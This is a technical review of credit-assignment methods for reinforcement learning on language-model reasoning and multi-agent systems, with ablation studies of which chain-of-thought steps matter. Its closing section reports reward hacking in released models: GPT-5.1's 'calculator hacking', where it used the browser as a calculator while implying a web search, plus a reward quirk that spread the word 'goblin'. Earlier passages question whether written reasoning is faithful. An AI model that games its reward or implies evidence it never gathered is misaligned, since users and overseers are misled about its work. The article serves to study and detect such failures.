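VinePPO does extra runs at every step. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead do them from one point in a failed attempt. The model first makes an ordinary group of attempts at each problem. The training program then returns to an earlier step in a failed attempt and has the model write a second group of endings from there. It compares these endings with one another and updates the model only on the text after the restart. This at least doubles the number of runs, although the restarted ones are shorter.

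Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts from a random point, while in Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) the model looks for its own first mistake and restarts just before it. Both methods use the results to estimate the advantage.

The theoretical case for choosing the point carefully depends on p, the share of points at which some better choice would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. If an oracle could identify those points and there was little to gain elsewhere, training would need only p² times as many samples, and the guaranteed improvement per update would be 1/(2p) times as large. With p at 0.1, training would need a hundredth of the samples and each update would have five times the guaranteed improvement.

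The model is an imperfect oracle. Restarts from text without a mistake led to a right answer nearly twice as often as restarts from text that already contained one. Even so, SRPO did better than GRPO across ten benchmarks of mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On a coding benchmark, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and RRPO. SRPO and RRPO add the same number of endings, so extra samples alone can't explain the difference between them.

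However, SRPO does not measure how much the mistake reduced the chance of success, because it does not compare the new endings with endings that keep the mistake. It therefore cannot distinguish a fatal error from one the model would usually have corrected. It also restarts only failed attempts, so a formatting check in a successful attempt still gets the same positive credit as the fix.

### When no attempt succeeds

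Every method so far needs some successful runs. Prakash and Buvanesh tested what happens when every run fails, using a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten nodes long, lead out from the centre of a network. The model has to find the path to a given end point. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model never solved it.

This model finished with a success rate of zero under all four training methods: VinePPO, progress rewards, a variant of GRPO, and a method that rewards getting at least one right answer in several attempts. VinePPO failed because the chance of success was zero before and after every step, so every step received zero credit. Using more endings per step did not help, and neither did training for about five times as long.

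The failure of progress rewards is more surprising, because Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could solve the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, and these gave nonzero credit to 50–60% of steps early in training. The model still learned to fill its answers with repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the model. The result comes from one small model and from their own implementations of the methods, since some had no official code.

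Training worked after an equal number of easier puzzles, with five paths of five nodes, was added and only right answers were rewarded. The easier puzzles had to require the same skill as the harder ones. With two-path puzzles, the model learned to try only two paths, and with two-node paths it learned to look up the answer directly. Better credit assignment can divide credit among the steps of an occasional success, but here there were no successes to credit until the data changed.

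### Editing a step

In Intervention Training (*InT*), Yang, Bai and colleagues (January 2026) had a model compare its failed attempt with a correct reference solution, find its first mistake and write one replacement step. They then trained the model to imitate the text before the mistake followed by the replacement, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. InT assigns no number to any step, so it produces no credit to use as an estimate or a reward, although Zhang's survey describes it as giving steps high or low credit according to whether a change alters the outcome.

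Yang, Bai and colleagues did measure how much the replacements helped. They took 334 competition problems that a model with four billion parameters had failed in all of 128 attempts, and had it continue from different starting points:

| Text the model continued from | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% |
| The steps before the first mistake | 0.073% |
| Those steps and the mistake | 0.071% |
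| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% |

The importance of the mistake depends almost entirely on what replaces it. If the model tries again from the same point, removing the mistake raises the success rate by about 0.001 percentage points, so re-run ablation would give it almost no blame. If the default action is the informed replacement, the mistake gets about 1.5 points of blame.

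The second figure partly reflects information from the reference solution. Yang, Bai and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a replacement can still point to the right method. Without the reference solution, the gain was much smaller. The full procedure improved accuracy by about 14% on a set of problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. It needs reference solutions and an extra query to analyse each failed attempt, but it does not need branched runs to estimate the value of every step.

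### Making a model unlearn a step

A model that loses a line of reasoning can often write an equivalent line later. Interventional step credit, from October 2026, aims to prevent such repairs by changing the model instead of the text. For each step, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, take these measurements:

1. They give the original model the text before the step and have it answer immediately.
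2. They train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step after that text.
3. They give the copy the same text and measure how likely it is to produce the same answer.

The credit is the size of the change in the answer's average log-probability:

credit = | log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the copy |

Neither model writes any further reasoning, so the copy cannot make up for a missing step. A step can therefore get high credit here even if the model would normally recover without it, although VinePPO would give that step almost none. If two calculations produce the same result, the first can get more credit than the second, which should get little because the text before it already contains the result.

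The measure does not distinguish steps that help from steps that harm. The credit is log 2, or about 0.69, whether unlearning a step halves or doubles the probability of a one-token answer. The answer is also only the model's guess at that point, so a step can receive high credit for making a wrong guess more likely.

Li, Bai and colleagues found that unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning low-credit ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar in both groups, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the changed answers.

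Each step needs its own altered copy, which takes five training updates. A set of 1,000 solutions with 100 steps each would need 100,000 copies. The researchers therefore measured credit for 1,000 solutions per model, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a classifier to predict the labels during reinforcement learning.

The outcome reward includes a small penalty for long answers, and the labels then rescale the credit. When a correct solution has positive credit, its unimportant steps get 50% or 70% of that credit, depending on the model. When a correct solution has negative credit because it is too long, its important steps get zero. Incorrect solutions keep their ordinary credit.

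This rescaling deliberately changes the average direction of learning. Suppose a useless check appears equally often in correct solutions, where it gets a credit of +0.5, and incorrect ones, where it gets −0.5. Its average credit is normally zero. If the program halves the positive credit, the average falls to −0.125, while an important step that appears equally often in both still averages zero. The model therefore learns to skip the check. The scheme discourages any harmless but useless step that the classifier recognises, whereas an accurate estimate of the advantage would neither encourage nor discourage it.

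On average across six mathematics benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model's answers became 62% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. A method with the same form of length penalty but no step credit reached 73.7%, but its answers were 70% longer. The step labels therefore seem to have improved conciseness far more than accuracy. Li, Bai and colleagues also replaced unlearning with a simpler method that disturbs the text of a step, which gave similar accuracy and somewhat longer answers.

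### Removing or replacing an agent's message

Some systems divide a problem between several language models that exchange messages. In Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. Their method, CCPO, measures the Thinker's contribution by having the Solver also answer without the message:

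Thinker's credit = reward with the message − reward without it

CCPO rewards the Thinker for the difference between the Solver's results with and without the Thinker's message. This is re-run ablation with silence as the default action. If the Solver would have succeeded alone, the Thinker gets zero. The Thinker can't increase its reward by sabotaging the Solver's separate answer, because that answer doesn't depend on the message. The Solver can't be left out, since nobody else gives an answer, so its credit blends its results with and without the Thinker.

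A later stage of Li, Tian and colleagues' procedure restores the undeserved reinforcement of redundant messages that they say a credit of zero removes. Suppose the Solver always succeeds alone, and succeeds with three of the Thinker's four messages. The differences between its success with each message and its success alone are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The procedure subtracts their average, which leaves +0.25 for each of the three redundant messages and −0.75 for the harmful one. GRPO gives the same credits without needing the Solver to answer alone. The procedure also squashes the differences and divides by their standard deviation. Because there are only two distinct values here, the result still matches that of the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation.

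In general, pairing each of the Thinker's messages with one of the Solver's separate answers mostly adds noise, because those answers carry no information about which message was better. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that removing an agent measures the value of having it present and shifts the credit for all its possible messages by the same amount.

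Chen and colleagues' method, C3, compares messages instead. It returns to the point where an agent wrote, samples several alternative messages from that agent, and lets the other agents finish the task a few times after each one:

credit of a message = average reward after it − average reward after the alternatives

Suppose a Thinker is equally likely to write either of two messages. The Solver succeeds 60% of the time after the first message, 80% after the second, and 50% with no message. Credit based on removing the message compares each success rate with the 50% rate, which gives +0.1 and +0.3. C3's credits average −0.1 and +0.1, which are the messages' advantages relative to the 70% average success rate across both messages. Training uses C3's credits as estimates of these advantages.

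C3 does not have to use more compute than ordinary training. For each problem, Chen and colleagues sampled two messages from the first agent and four answers to each, ten messages in total, whereas eight separate attempts would have needed sixteen. When answers were longer, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than a method that trains a network to predict value.

The C3 experiments also tested the credits themselves, which is rare in this literature. Alternative messages were ranked by their average reward over 16 fresh runs, and this ranking was compared with C3's. When C3 used four runs per message, the rank correlation was 0.69. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 runs correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best possible result. A network trained on the same runs reached 0.29 and remained below C3 even with two or four times as much data.

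The credits became much less reliable in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each message into two halves and compared the resulting rankings. For the first message, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the correlation fell mainly because the choice of first message hardly affected the outcome in the ten-agent chain, so unbiased credit for that message was almost entirely chance.

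SCAR, introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values. According to Zhang's survey, it divides the outcome reward among segments of one model's reasoning rather than among agents, and estimates the values from a sample of combinations of segments. Redundant segments should then share the credit equally, and rewarding a single model with these shares would not change its goal.

### Restoring the past or imagining it

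Most of these comparisons depend on returning to an earlier moment, and re-feeding the transcript restores neither the model's internal state nor its environment. The difference in internal state may matter little, since Chen and colleagues cite a study in which re-feeding introduced small errors that nearly averaged out. But failing to restore the environment can give a coding agent's steps badly wrong credit. For example, if a program restarts the agent from the transcript of turn 10 while the disk still holds the fix the agent made at turn 30, the tests pass whatever the agent does. Every step after turn 10 then looks useless, however many times the program repeats the run.

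Chen and colleagues call their credit exact only when the log contains everything that affects what happens next, or when the system can resample any missing random events. Their agents meet this condition because they exchange text and use no outside tools. It would fail if an agent depended on a website that had since changed.

The alternative is to have a model judge or imagine what would have happened. Zhang sorts the resulting evidence into four tiers:

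1. The experimenter restores the earlier state and runs the alternative.
2. The experimenter compares logged episodes, under explicit assumptions about what influenced the choices.
3. A model simulates the alternative.
4. A model predicts or judges a step's value without running anything.

C3 belongs in the first tier when its log is complete. VinePPO and the restart methods come close to that tier for written reasoning, but re-feeding introduces errors. The trained scorer in *Rewarding Progress* belongs in the fourth tier, although it was trained on real runs. Interventional step credit is harder to place because it does change the model but measures the model's confidence in an answer instead of the outcome.

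Zhang also checked 42 papers for six problems that make credit hard to measure:

| Problem | Methods that address it, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| No reliable way to check a step when it happens | 32 |
| The same text can lead to different results | 24 |
| Steps of different kinds, such as messages and tool calls | 20 |
| Exact replay is impossible | 19 |
| The log omits part of the state | 10 |
| One agent's action changes what other agents do | 7 |

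These figures count the methods designed to deal with each problem. They don't measure how many of those methods succeed or how common the problem is. The 42 papers were not a random sample. Two researchers classified them independently and agreed on 88.5% of the entries. Few of the methods address hidden state, although it can leave even the sign of a step's credit undetermined.

### What higher accuracy can show

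An accurate estimate of the advantage has the same average effect on training as GRPO's uniform credit, apart from details such as rescaling and clipping. If VinePPO or C3 does better than GRPO with the same problems and starting model, the most direct explanation is that its estimates are less noisy. Less noise can improve training even if the method doesn't identify which step produced a success.

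CCPO is a useful test because subtracting the average removes most of what the Thinker's separate credit was meant to add. In 18 comparisons using GRPO for training, CCPO still beat a shared reward 13 times. The gains on a set of 500 mathematics problems were 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, but a single score of 60% on that set has a standard error of about 2 points. On another benchmark, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation. The Solver's different reward could also have contributed to the results.

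Li, Tian and colleagues also tried a method in which the two agents rate themselves and each other, and the ratings slightly adjust the outcome reward. In 15 comparisons between this method and CCPO using a different training algorithm, CCPO did better in six, the ratings did better in six, and three were ties. Assigning credit by running the task without the Thinker therefore had no clear advantage over using the agents' ratings.

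C3 provides better evidence that more accurate credit helps. All the methods used the same number of final answers per problem and had five training runs each. C3 reached 82.8% on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave every message in an attempt the same credit and 69.3% for one with a value network. Chen and colleagues had shown separately that C3's credits were more accurate than those of such a network.

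Those results came from answers limited to 512 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit. With a 2,048-token limit, a partly different set of benchmarks, and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and the value network by 1.2.

Chen and colleagues checked C3 against a 16-run reference that is itself an average over what the other agents might do next. If a later agent would always have corrected a bad message, the reference gives a good message zero credit. C3 can therefore match the reference perfectly and still give no credit to the message that led to the right answer.

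## Ablation studies of which reasoning steps matter

Finished reasoning is easier to test than an agent in training, because researchers can delete or change a step, have the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes. They have done this mainly to learn whether a model's written reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, reflects how the model reached its answer. The results are also relevant to assigning credit to individual steps, because they suggest that language models write many steps that have little effect on their answers. Some researchers have trained models to omit these steps.

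### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that much later work builds on. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 written solutions to each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then changed the solutions in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately.
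- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that its wording carries hidden information useful to the model.

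Cutting the reasoning short had very different effects on different tasks. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. A step can influence an answer without improving it, and the tasks where answers depended most on the reasoning were not always the ones where reasoning helped most. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the reasoning more than those for any task except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

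Inserting a mistake is a re-run ablation in which the default action is a wrong step. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the reasoning, or the model may have corrected the mistake. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026) still uses all four tests, to compare reasoning in different languages.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence of a solution separately. They stop the reasoning just after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, whether right or wrong. They then add a random number between −3 and 3 to each number in the sentence, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers, and record the probability again.

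They make this comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too:

necessity = P(y* | earlier steps, step) − P(y* | earlier steps, altered step)

sufficiency = P(y* | altered earlier steps, step) − P(y* | altered earlier steps, altered step)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

The second comparison can detect redundant steps that the first misses. Suppose a solution calculates the same quantity by two different methods. The model gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 if at least one calculation is intact, and 0.05 if neither is. The second calculation's necessity is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, because the first calculation still supplies the result. Its sufficiency, measured with the first calculation altered, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The score is therefore 0.45. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition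 identify redundant causes in a similar way, by supposing that the other step did not happen.

However, altering all the earlier numbers at once can hide the role of a redundant step. Suppose the answer needs an earlier result C as well as either of the two calculations, so that Y = C and (A or B). When Zhao and colleagues test B for sufficiency, they alter C along with A, so the answer fails whether or not B is intact. B then scores zero on both tests. They would have to alter A but not C to reveal B's role.

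Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. To score that low, the two changes in probability must add up to no more than one percentage point. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about a third for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of these steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. On competition problems, only 6.4% of one smaller model's steps scored above 0.3.

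Long solutions would have many low necessity scores even if every step were useful. A step's necessity, measured by deleting the step, is how much it raised the probability of the final answer. These increases can't add up to more than 1 over a whole solution, so the average necessity of 200 such steps can't exceed 0.005.

Making the model answer immediately also lowers the scores of early steps. If an answer needs both steps A and B, and A comes first, the model cannot give the answer just after A whether or not A is intact, so A scores zero even though the solution needed it. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher average scores for later steps.

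### What the pruning results show

Zhao and colleagues also removed steps from finished solutions by Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead. So the scores identify text that the model can omit when it gives its final answer.

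Because this is a frozen ablation, removing the plan from a solution can still leave behind the results it led to. The experiment therefore does not show that the model could have produced those results without the plan.

Retraining is a better test of that. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 solutions to MATH problems, each with half its steps removed. They compared it with the original model and with two other methods for shortening solutions:

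| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| Training on concise solutions | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Training on solutions pruned by score | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

Zhao and colleagues report a 66% reduction in length on MATH, but going from 732 tokens to 488 is a 33% reduction. The 66% figure is close to the share of tokens that remained.

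A one-third reduction with no loss of accuracy is still a good result. The 11-point gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, is harder to interpret because the comparison includes no model trained on unpruned solutions or on solutions with random steps removed. Some of the gain could come from the extra training itself.

### Steps the model can replace

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use re-run ablation instead. A set of steps is sufficient if it leads to the right answer. A single step is necessary if replacing it and continuing from there leads to a wrong one. They combine the two in the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, a quantity from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

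PNS = P(right with the original step, and wrong with the replacement)

If the original steps always lead to the right answer, this becomes:

PNS = 1 − P(right with the replacement)

To estimate a reasoning step's score, the method has one model write a replacement with a different meaning and finish the solution several times. Another model then judges the results. The method keeps the steps that score above a threshold, removes the others, and repeats the process until every remaining step passes.

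On GSM8K, this reduced the average solution length from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The reduction is plausible because a capable model can make up for the loss of almost any single step in an easy problem. Similarly, a first fix gets less credit when the agent has a reliable backup.

The rise in accuracy needs more explanation, because the algorithm takes the right answer as an input and prunes only the solutions that reach it. Deleting steps from correct solutions can't fix the 10% that are wrong, so the published algorithm cannot raise accuracy above 90% on the same problems. Either Yu and colleagues used some further procedure on the failed problems, or the two percentages cover different sets of solutions. In either case, a method that uses the right answer to choose what to keep does not show how well a model would do without it.

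Yu and colleagues also tested models that did not receive the answer. They showed some models pruned solutions as examples and trained others on them:

| Test on GSM8K | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the right answer available | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, shown pruned examples | 8.0 → 5.3 | 93.6% → 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on pruned solutions | 14.4 → 12.8 | 77.9% → 84.2% |
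| DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on pruned solutions | 27.5 → 11.6 | 87.5% → 86.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained on pruned solutions | 18.6 → 14.0 | 92.6% → 92.4% |

Solutions became shorter in every case, but by much less than the original pruning would suggest. Accuracy rose for one of the three trained models and fell slightly for the other two. The one that improved reached 83.4% when Yu and colleagues trained it on the unpruned solutions, so pruning accounts for less than one point of its gain. The large language model shown pruned examples improved, but its prompt also included instructions to be accurate and avoid unnecessary steps. On the harder MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%.

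Comparing pruned with unpruned training data gives stronger support for the method. Across three models and four benchmarks, models trained on pruned solutions were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### Plans that matter later

Some steps matter because of what the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences each. They measured how much each sentence mattered in two ways. The first made the model answer immediately, as Zhao and colleagues do. The second let the model finish the solution 100 times starting just after the sentence and 100 times starting just before it. Of the runs that started before the sentence, they counted only those in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

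Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect in the method that made the model answer immediately, while those containing plans or decisions to reconsider had the largest effect in the method that let it continue reasoning.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on course to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually finding the right answer rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion. The True-Thinking Score also relies on immediate answers, so it probably undervalues plans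 for the same reason.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle answers with several sufficient causes, and that they did not formally study error correction. They also left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of new runs gave the same answer, which excludes many of the checks that models make once they have found a solution.

A third method in the same paper blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures how this changes the probabilities of the words in later sentences. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared these measurements with a map of which steps build on which, which language models made by reading the text. The measurements predicted the links in the map barely better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. The method may mostly detect how close steps are in the text, or the model may not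 use its steps the way a reader would expect.

### Backups inside the model

Redundancy is also a problem for experiments that disable parts of a neural network to find out what those parts do. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such experiments systematically miss redundant causes because they rely on a form of the but-for test.

Mueller's real examples are cases of preemption. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. In some experiments, when one head or layer was disabled, another took over its function. Researchers call the heads that take over "backup heads" and the compensation between layers the "Hydra effect".

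Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the active component but not its backup, unless the experimenter disables the active one first. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, disabling the active component does not change the output, so ordinary ablation misses that component too. To detect it, the experimenter has to hold the backup at its original, inactive level, which is possible in a network because the experimenter can set each component separately.

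In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of two components in a large language model doing the same work at the same time. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so disabling one component still makes a measurable difference. Complete redundancy is probably more common in written reasoning, since a solution may state the same result several times.

Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones, and testing combinations where possible. The sufficiency test applies a similar idea to text by adding an intact step to damaged reasoning.

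The paper also warns against joining local dependences into a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder, and their survival depends on ducking, but the boulder does not help them survive. Similarly, a model may make a mistake, notice it and correct it. The correction depends on the mistake, and the right answer depends on the correction. A rule that passed credit back along these links would reward the mistake.

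### Checks that find nothing

Language models often check their work, and most checks confirm what they had already written. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and for most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra text made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) found that 85–95% of checks on intermediate results uncovered no error.

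A check that finds no error is a needless precaution, like reinstalling a library that already worked. Suppose a model writes 17 × 24 = 408, then confirms it with 340 + 68 = 408. The answer is still 408 without the check, so both frozen and re-run ablation give the check no credit.

Now suppose the model gets such multiplications wrong 10% of the time, and a check corrects 80% of the mistakes without spoiling any right answers. In 100 solutions, 90 checks confirm a correct result, 8 correct a mistake and 2 miss a mistake. Checking changes nothing in 92 of the solutions, but it raises the success rate from 90% to 98%, an average benefit of 0.08 per solution. As with the reinstallation, an effect of zero in one solution is weak evidence about whether the model should check next time.

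The sufficiency test partly deals with this problem, because it puts an error before the check. If someone changes the first line to 17 × 24 = 410 and the model still answers 408, it has used the check. But the test keeps the check's original wording, so a check that reads only "That matches" gives the model no correct number to use, even if the model would have found the mismatch if it had written a new check.

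| Step | Step altered | Earlier steps altered too |
|---|---|---|
| Check that repeats the result, which the model uses | No change | Answer depends on the step |
| "That matches", from a model that would have noticed an error | No change | No change |
| Filler | No change | No change |

An experimenter could distinguish the last two by inserting an error before the check, then comparing the model's success rate when it writes a new check with its rate when it skips checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tests whether models detect and correct errors as they reason. A model trained to verify its own solutions did much better than either the original model or one trained only to solve problems.

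Some low-scoring checks seem to have no influence. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a solution contained a correct check, but the model followed altered numbers from earlier steps and gave a wrong answer. They then shifted the model's internal activity during the check in a direction found by comparing high-scoring steps with low-scoring ones. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. The text therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model had not been using it.

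In other cases, the model may not need the written work at all. One example is a check that a trigonometric expression simplifies to cot x. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in 100 billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. If the model can simplify the expression without writing anything down, every line of the solution is redundant.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to estimate when they settle on an answer, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The estimate and the written reasoning matched on whether the model had reached its answer at only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps where the internal estimate hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

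This is good evidence that the particular text was unnecessary, but not that checking is unnecessary in general. The researchers selected these steps because the internal estimate hardly moved, so a check that found an error and changed the model's answer would have been excluded.

Checks are useful when they find errors. Lee and colleagues found that when models explicitly corrected a step partway through a solution, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. They also found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Penalising every wrong step would therefore punish many harmless errors.

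Kang et al. and Long et al. both found that models reflect more on easier problems than on harder ones, so models do not seem to check most where it would help most. This would fit training having reinforced reflection whether or not it was needed, but neither study shows that reward created the pattern.

### Using the scores as rewards

Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could use the True-Thinking Score as a reward in reinforcement learning, to discourage steps with little effect. The score would be a poor reward in its present form, partly because, like interventional step credit, it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

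How designers combine the scores would also matter. In the earlier example with two calculations of the same quantity, the first scores 0.9, because no earlier step supplies the result, and the second scores 0.45. If the reward is the sum of the scores, adding the second calculation raises it from 0.9 to 1.35, and further copies raise it again. If the reward is the average, the second calculation lowers it from 0.9 to 0.675, which discourages using a second method that could reveal an error.

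Penalising only the steps that score near zero has a similar drawback. Suppose the designers subtract 0.1 for each such step, and the model's checks are worded so that they score near zero unless they correct a mistake. In the multiplication example, checking adds an average of 0.08 to the reward from right answers but subtracts an average of 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092 in penalties. Training would discourage checking even though it raises the success rate by eight percentage points.

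Training a model to imitate pruned solutions is safer, because the model can't increase its reward by manipulating the scores. But pruning may still remove useful checks, since checks are least likely to find an error in solutions that reached the right answer. Kang and colleagues also found that apparently useless reflection can be valuable as training data. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were about four points more accurate than models trained on solutions cut off at the first. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, not from later corrections.

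Long and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring the value of a check before its result is known. They label past checks in hindsight, as unnecessary if they found no error. But when a model begins a new check, their program looks up similar past checks and interrupts the new one only if most of those were unnecessary. It therefore uses how often similar checks found errors to estimate whether the new one is worthwhile. The method reduced token use by up to 20.3% while keeping accuracy about the same.

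Reinforcement learning can make the same trade-off without scoring individual steps if the reward combines the final outcome with a small penalty for length. If the added length of a check lowers the reward by 0.02, the check is worth making when it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. The multiplication check, which raises it by eight, would still be worth making, but a check that never catches anything would not. However, the model needs many episodes to learn the difference, because even the useful check changes the outcome in only 8 solutions out of 100.

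## Cases reported from released models

OpenAI has described two habits that its released models learned in training. Google has described a third, from a small training run that was not part of any production model's training. Each habit began when training rewarded or penalised something that tends to accompany good or bad behaviour.

### A calculator presented as a search

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's researchers call this *calculator hacking*. In December 2025, they traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

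One reason to reward web use is that good answers to factual questions often follow a search. But if the reward depends only on whether the model opened the browser, the model gets the same reward for using it to calculate a sum as for looking something up. The S1-VL reward that gives full marks for a single tool call has the same weakness.

In its tests of GPT-5.4, OpenAI labels this behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The calculator call may still have helped with the answer, since a calculator is more reliable at arithmetic than the model alone. But it did not supply the evidence that the model implied it had found. An ablation that removed the call and checked only the final answer could therefore show that the step was useful without revealing the deception.

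Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have caught calculator hacking before release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.1 write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They treat this as limited evidence that the audit would find others, because they already knew about this one and it was fairly common.

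Calculator hacking continued in later models. Williams and colleagues measured 11 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 (about one reply in 2,800) for GPT-5.4. They also tracked six other ways a model can mislead users about what it knows or has done, such as inventing facts or tool results. Calculator hacking made up about 1% of cases across all seven categories for GPT-5.2 and 3% for GPT-5.4, although one reply can count in several categories.

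For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues blame the error mainly on differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Credit rules that re-run part of an episode have the same problem.

### A playful reward and its goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

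The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern in where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in them as in other responses.

For each task, OpenAI then compared the responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure measures how consistent the preference was. A consistent preference does not cancel out over many episodes, whereas an accidental one tends to.

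The comparison doesn't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised the score instead. A frozen ablation could settle this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word, leaving the rest of the response unchanged, and scoring it again. If every word in a response gets the same credit, training reinforces "goblin" in either case. But the remedy depends on the answer, because assigning credit more finely would help only if the word itself didn't raise the score.

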